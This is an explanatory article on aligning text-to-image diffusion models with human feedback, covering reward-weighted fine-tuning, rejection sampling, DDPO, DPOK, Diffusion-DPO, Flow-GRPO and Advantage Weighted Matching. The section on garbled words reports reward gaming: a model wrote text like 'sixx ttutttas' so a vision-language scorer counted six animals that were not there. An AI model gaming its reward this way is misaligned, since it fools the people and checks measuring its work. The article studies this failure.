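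Lee and colleagues describe several visible faults in the fine-tuned model's images. For some prompts, the images are oversaturated and do not look like photographs. The model sometimes duplicates objects, and its images for a single prompt can be less varied than before. It also still sometimes draws the wrong number of objects. But it produced reasonable images for prompts very different from those it was trained on, such as an oil painting of sunflowers or a zombie in the style of Picasso.

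Lee et al. offered three explanations for the loss of fidelity: the labelers mainly judged how well images matched their prompts, the human data covered a narrow range of prompts, and the LAION subset was small. The table supports the second and third to some extent, since adding more varied images helped each time. It does not test the first, which would require labels that also penalize ugly images. Lee et al. expected larger datasets and better optimization to reduce the loss, which they compared to the "alignment tax", a drop in other abilities that researchers had seen after similar training of language models.

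### Selecting images instead of training

A reward model can also improve results without fine-tuning. In rejection sampling, the original model generates several images and the reward model picks the best. Lee et al. generated 16 images per prompt and kept the top four. Compared with four random images from the same model, the selected images won at least seven votes on alignment for 46 percent of prompts, close to the fine-tuned model's 50 percent. Fidelity did not drop, as expected, since every image came from the unmodified model.

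The arithmetic makes this less surprising. If 36 percent of a prompt's images are good and the reward model ranks them perfectly, about 96 percent of the top four will be good, compared with 84 percent after one ideal round of training. The actual reward model put about one pair in five in the wrong order, so the real figure for the top four must be lower than 96 percent.

In a direct comparison with rejection sampling, the fine-tuned model won at least seven votes on alignment for 20 percent of the prompts, compared with 10 percent for rejection sampling. On fidelity, the fine-tuned model won clearly for only 3 percent of the prompts, compared with 20 percent for rejection sampling. Its alignment advantage was largest for counting unseen objects, where it received 53.3 percent of the votes to rejection sampling's 27.2 percent, but it lost on fidelity in that category, 26.1 percent to 52.2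 percent. For counting seen objects, rejection sampling was slightly ahead on alignment, 35.0 percent to 32.8 percent.

Selecting the best image from a batch fails when none of the images is correct. If the original model gets "five wolves" right 5 percent of the time, 44 percent of 16-image batches will contain no correct image. Training can help in those cases if the model applies what it learned from "five dogs" to wolves. Perhaps the reward model was also worse at recognizing a correct picture of an animal it had no labels for.

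The main argument for fine-tuning is therefore that it can save compute. Rejection sampling generates four images for each one it keeps, every time someone uses the model. Fine-tuning requires extra compute only once, in this case for 5.12 million training examples. If each example takes about as much compute as three denoising steps, and generating an image takes 50 steps, then fine-tuning uses less compute overall after roughly 100,000 kept images. A public image service would pass that number quickly. Someone who wants a few hundred pictures would do better with rejection sampling, which would also produce better-looking images. Lee and colleagues note that the two methods can be combined by using the reward model to select among the fine-tuned model's images, but they did not test this.

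## The methods that replaced the update: DPOK, DDPO, Diffusion-DPO and later work

Lee et al. put off reinforcement learning because they expected it to take a lot of tuning. Within three months, two teams had applied it to Stable Diffusion. Black and colleagues released DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization) in May 2023, and a group that included eight of Lee et al.'s nine authors released DPOK the same month. Both methods keep the reward model and replace weighted imitation with a policy gradient, an update that makes the steps behind high-reward images more likely.

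### Denoising steps as actions

The probability of a finished diffusion image is an integral that nobody can compute, but the probability of a single step is easy. The sampler computes a mean $\mu_\theta$ from the current noisy image and the prompt, then adds Gaussian noise of a known size $\sigma_t$, so

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

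Black and colleagues treat the noisy image, the step number and the prompt as a situation, and the slightly cleaner image as the action taken in it. The reward comes only after the last step. The gradient of the expected reward is then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x_0,c)\sum_{t}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\right]$$

where the average runs over paths that the current model generates. In each round, the model generates 256 images in 50 steps each, and training adjusts the network to make the steps behind the better images more likely. The reward can be any number that a program can attach to an image.

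The formula holds only for paths sampled from the current model, so strictly each batch can be used for only one update. A second version of DDPO makes four updates per batch. It corrects for the difference between the old and new models' step probabilities, and clips that correction to keep the model from changing much between batches.

In practice, Black and colleagues normalize each reward by subtracting the mean of past rewards for the same prompt and dividing by the standard deviation. An image that scores below average for its prompt then has a negative weight, which reverses its gradient and makes its steps less likely. Lee et al.'s rewards were always positive, so no image had a negative weight in their update. Subtracting the mean does not change the average policy gradient, but it makes estimates from a limited number of images much less noisy.

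Normalizing also makes a good image count for more on a hard prompt than on an easy one. In the earlier illustration, good images had a reward of 0.9 and bad ones 0.1. If 36 percent of the images for a count prompt are good, the normalized rewards are about +1.33 for a good image and −0.75 for a bad one. For a color prompt with 77 percent good images, they are about +0.55 and −1.83.

As with weighted imitation, a prompt provides no signal of its own when all its images are equally wrong. Black and colleagues still saw some such prompts improve. The original model never produced a correct image for "a dolphin riding a bike", but training on other animals and activities improved its results on that prompt.

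### Policy gradient against weighted imitation

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression (RWR) on Stable Diffusion v1.4, treating Lee et al.'s method as a single round of RWR. The three tasks rewarded small compressed file size, large compressed file size, and a high score from an aesthetic predictor trained on 176,000 human ratings. They tested two versions of RWR, one with exponential weights and one trained only on the highest-scoring images. For the same number of scored images, DDPO reached a higher reward than either version on all three tasks.

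RWR drew 10,000 images per round to DDPO's 256, so it trained on older samples. To see whether this explained RWR's worse performance, the DDPO team varied how often RWR resampled. More frequent resampling helped up to a point and then hurt, and RWR never matched DDPO.

This is good evidence against the update rule but less direct evidence against Lee et al.'s whole method. None of the three rewards measures whether an image matches its prompt, and the RWR runs had no equivalent of the LAION images that Lee et al. used to protect quality.

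### Garbled words instead of six turtles

Black and colleagues also trained for text-image alignment, without collecting human labels. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each image, and the reward was the similarity between its description and the prompt. After training, images matched prompts such as "a bear washing dishes" much better, but nearly all the images also looked more like cartoons or artwork.

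On prompts that specified a number of animals, the model overoptimized the reward by learning to put text in the picture that loosely resembled the number word. One image shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA treated the text as evidence of six animals, so the reward rose even though the count was wrong. Training for a large file size ended in pure noise. Black and colleagues had no automatic way to prevent overoptimization, so they looked through the saved versions of each model and picked the last one before the images deteriorated.

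### DPOK and the KL penalty

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, used the same kind of policy gradient and added a KL penalty. (Ying Fan, the first author, is not the Fan behind the online reward-weighted flow matching described earlier.) The divergence between two distributions of finished images involves the same impossible integral, so they penalize an upper bound on it, the sum of the divergences at each step. Since each step is a Gaussian with a fixed spread, this reduces to

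$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\Vert\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\big)\;\le\;\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert\mu_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right]$$

The average runs over images from the current model, so the penalty applies wherever the model has moved to.

DPOK used ImageReward as its reward model because it agreed with people better than CLIP did. ImageReward is an open model trained on a large set of human assessments of images and their prompts. The paper compared online training with weighted imitation on Stable Diffusion v1.5, giving each method 20,000 images and its own form of KL penalty. Each model was trained on only one of four prompts: "A green colored rabbit", "A cat and a dog", "Four wolves in the park" or "A dog on the moon".

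Eight raters compared sets of images from the two methods and on average preferred the online model on both text-image alignment and quality. The imitation models often produced oversaturated images, as Lee et al.'s model had, and sometimes had a lower aesthetic score than the original model. This comparison is closer to Lee et al.'s aims than the one in the DDPO work, but four single-prompt models provide little evidence about a general image generator.

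Fan and colleagues therefore also trained one model on 104 captions from MS-COCO. Its average ImageReward rose from 0.22 to 0.55, while its aesthetic score barely changed, from 5.39 to 5.43. Results were similar on 183 prompts from another benchmark, DrawBench. The reward gain is partly expected because they used the same reward model and prompts for training and evaluation. The aesthetic score is a more independent check. Fan and colleagues say that training on many prompts took longer and needed more tuning, the difficulty Lee et al. had originally worried about.

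Training with a reward learned from human judgments can also correct a wrong association. For the prompt "Four roses", the original model tended to produce pictures related to whiskey, because a whiskey brand has that name. After training on the prompt, it produced flowers, and the ImageReward score rose from −0.52 to 1.12.

The two teams disagreed about the KL penalty. Fan and colleagues trained on the green rabbit prompt with and without the penalty, and some images from the model trained without it had oversaturated colors and unnatural shapes. In weighted imitation, the penalty improved the aesthetic score but generally lowered the reward. They attributed the difference to the data the penalty applies to, which is new samples in online training but only the fixed dataset in imitation.

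Black and colleagues trained a single model on all four DPOK prompts without a KL penalty. They reported higher ImageReward and aesthetic scores than DPOK on every prompt after 20,000 scored images. They stopped training early by hand, citing earlier research suggesting that a KL penalty may do no more than early stopping.

Neither result settles the question. The rabbit test isolates the penalty but covers only one prompt. The four-prompt comparison used numbers from the DPOK paper, and it changed the learning rate and other settings along with the penalty. It also gave reason for caution, because the aesthetic score on "four wolves in the park" began to fall within 25,000 scored images.

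### Learning from preferences without a reward model

In November 2023, Wallace, Dang and colleagues, in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced Diffusion-DPO, which removes the separate reward model altogether. It starts from the solution of the KL-penalized objective, the original distribution tilted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Solving that formula for the reward gives

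$$r(c,x) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the difference between two images' rewards. The remaining ratio of the new model's probability to the original's can replace the reward, so training can fit the generator directly to people's choices.

The probabilities are again out of reach, so Wallace and colleagues replace them with denoising errors. For a preferred image $x^w$ and a rejected image $x^l$, the loss is

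$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[\Delta(x^w)-\Delta(x^l)]\big)\Big]$$

$$\Delta(x) = \lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2 - \lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\rVert^2$$

with constant factors absorbed into $\beta$. $\Delta(x)$ measures how much worse the new model is than the original at predicting the noise added to $x$. The loss falls when the new model gets better at denoising the preferred image, and also when it gets worse at denoising the rejected one. Bad images therefore push the model away, as they do in DDPO. But training is offline, as in Lee et al.'s work, and relies on an approximate likelihood, which Black and colleagues had objected to in RWR.

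The simpler loss made it practical to train on a much larger dataset, Pick-a-Pic, in which users of a web application wrote their own prompts and chose between pairs of generated images. After removing ties, Wallace and colleagues had 851,293 pairs from 58,960 prompts. They fine-tuned SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion v1.5, and had five people judge each comparison with the original model. The majority preferred the fine-tuned model's image 70.0 percent of the time on PartiPrompts, a benchmark of 1,632 captions. Win rates for visual appeal and for fit to the prompt were similar, so alignment improved without making the images less appealing.

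The team saw no stable improvement from DDPO on this data. They were testing public implementations of a rival method, so the result is weak evidence of what DDPO could do with careful tuning. But DDPO's own experiments had used at most 398 prompts, and Fan and colleagues had already found that training on many prompts was harder.

Simply imitating the preferred images helped Stable Diffusion v1.5 slightly, with a win rate of 55.5 percent, but any amount of it made SDXL worse. The images in Pick-a-Pic came from weaker models than SDXL, so training SDXL to copy even the better image in each pair lowered the quality of its output. Diffusion-DPO improved SDXL with the same pairs because it learns from the difference between the two images.

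A reward model can still help with this loss. When Wallace and colleagues replaced the human choices with PickScore's ranking of the same pairs, the win rate for Stable Diffusion v1.5 rose from 59.8 to 63.3 percent. They suggest that the reward model in effect cleaned noisy labels.

*Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (Li, Kallidromitis et al. 2024) introduced Diffusion-KTO, which returns to a binary label for each image, like those Lee et al. collected.

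### Flow-GRPO and the price of the penalty

By 2025 many leading open generators used flow matching, in which the usual sampler is deterministic after the initial noise. A step without randomness has no useful probability for a policy gradient to raise. Flow-GRPO gets around this during training by using an equivalent sampler that adds noise at each step. As *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) sets out, the method then generates a group of $G$ images for each prompt and gives image $i$ the advantage

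$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

This is close to DDPO's normalized reward, with the average taken over the current group instead of past images.

Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 63 to 95 percent and its counting score from 50 to 95 percent. The 2023 models had been weakest at counting, so this is a large change, although Flow-GRPO used GenEval's own rules as its training reward.

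The best argument for keeping a KL penalty is the earlier result that image quality collapsed without one in these experiments, but the penalty slows training. When Xue, Ge and colleagues (2026) tripled the weight of their penalty in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, training stayed stable but was slower and ended with a lower GenEval score. They kept the lower weight, and measured drift from a moving average of the model's recent versions instead of from the original model.

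*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (Nahim, Khan and Ju, 2026) describes a compromise, ADRPO, which relaxes the penalty for images with a high advantage and tightens it for the rest. They report that it outperforms a fixed penalty on text-image alignment. But ADRPO seems to depend on a trustworthy reward, since an image that exploits a flaw in the reward, such as the garbled "six", would also have a high advantage.

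### Back to a weighted denoising loss

Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM), first released in 2025, returns to an update much like Lee et al.'s. The model generates a group of images, the reward model or rule scores them, and training adds noise to the finished images and applies the ordinary pre-training loss, weighted by advantage:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[A(x_0,c)\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(\epsilon-x_0)\rVert^2\Big]$$

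plus a penalty for drift. Here $v_\theta$ is the velocity that a flow-matching network predicts.

AWM differs from the 2023 update in two main ways. It is online, and the main experiments use each batch for a single update. Its weights can also be negative, so training moves the model away from bad images, whereas Lee et al.'s loss still moved it toward them, only less strongly. Xue and colleagues explicitly contrast their signed, linear weights with the exponential ones of RWR, although Nahim and colleagues describe AWM's weights as exponentiated, which would make them all positive.

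Xue and colleagues also partly answer the objection that weighted denoising losses rest on an approximate likelihood. DDPO's exact step probability is also a squared error, but it compares the network's prediction with the next, less noisy image, whereas the pre-training loss uses the clean image. They prove that, for fresh samples and ignoring the error from using a finite number of steps, the two losses have the same average gradient at each noise level, up to a positive factor. The noisy target only adds variance. In pre-training tests on two small-image datasets, a model trained with noisy targets had a worse FID throughout than one trained with clean targets.

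So the exact step probabilities give DDPO no better update direction, on average, than a weighted denoising loss with the same signed weights. This makes it more likely that RWR performed worse than DDPO for other reasons, perhaps because its weights were never negative or because it made many updates on each set of samples. AWM's likelihood is still approximate, and the proof does not cover Lee et al.'s 10,000 updates on a fixed set of images.

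AWM reached a GenEval score of 98.5 percent, against Flow-GRPO's 95. The survey reports that it matches Flow-GRPO 8 to 24 times faster, a range that corresponds to the first column of speed-ups here, all for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Reward | Speed-up, early settings | Speed-up, later settings |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 8.0× | 16.5× |
| Legible text in images | 23.6× | 19.1× |
| PickScore | 10.5× | 34.7× |

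The early runs used the same sampling settings as Flow-GRPO, while the later runs also switched to a more efficient sampler with 14 steps instead of 20. The early runs are therefore the better measure of what the new loss contributes. Nahim and colleagues caution that the figures in their comparison come from separate papers and were not obtained under identical conditions.

The evidence on image variety is more limited. Xue and colleagues show that the outputs of FLUX, another flow-matching generator, still differ from one another after 600 training steps, but they include only four images for each of four prompts.
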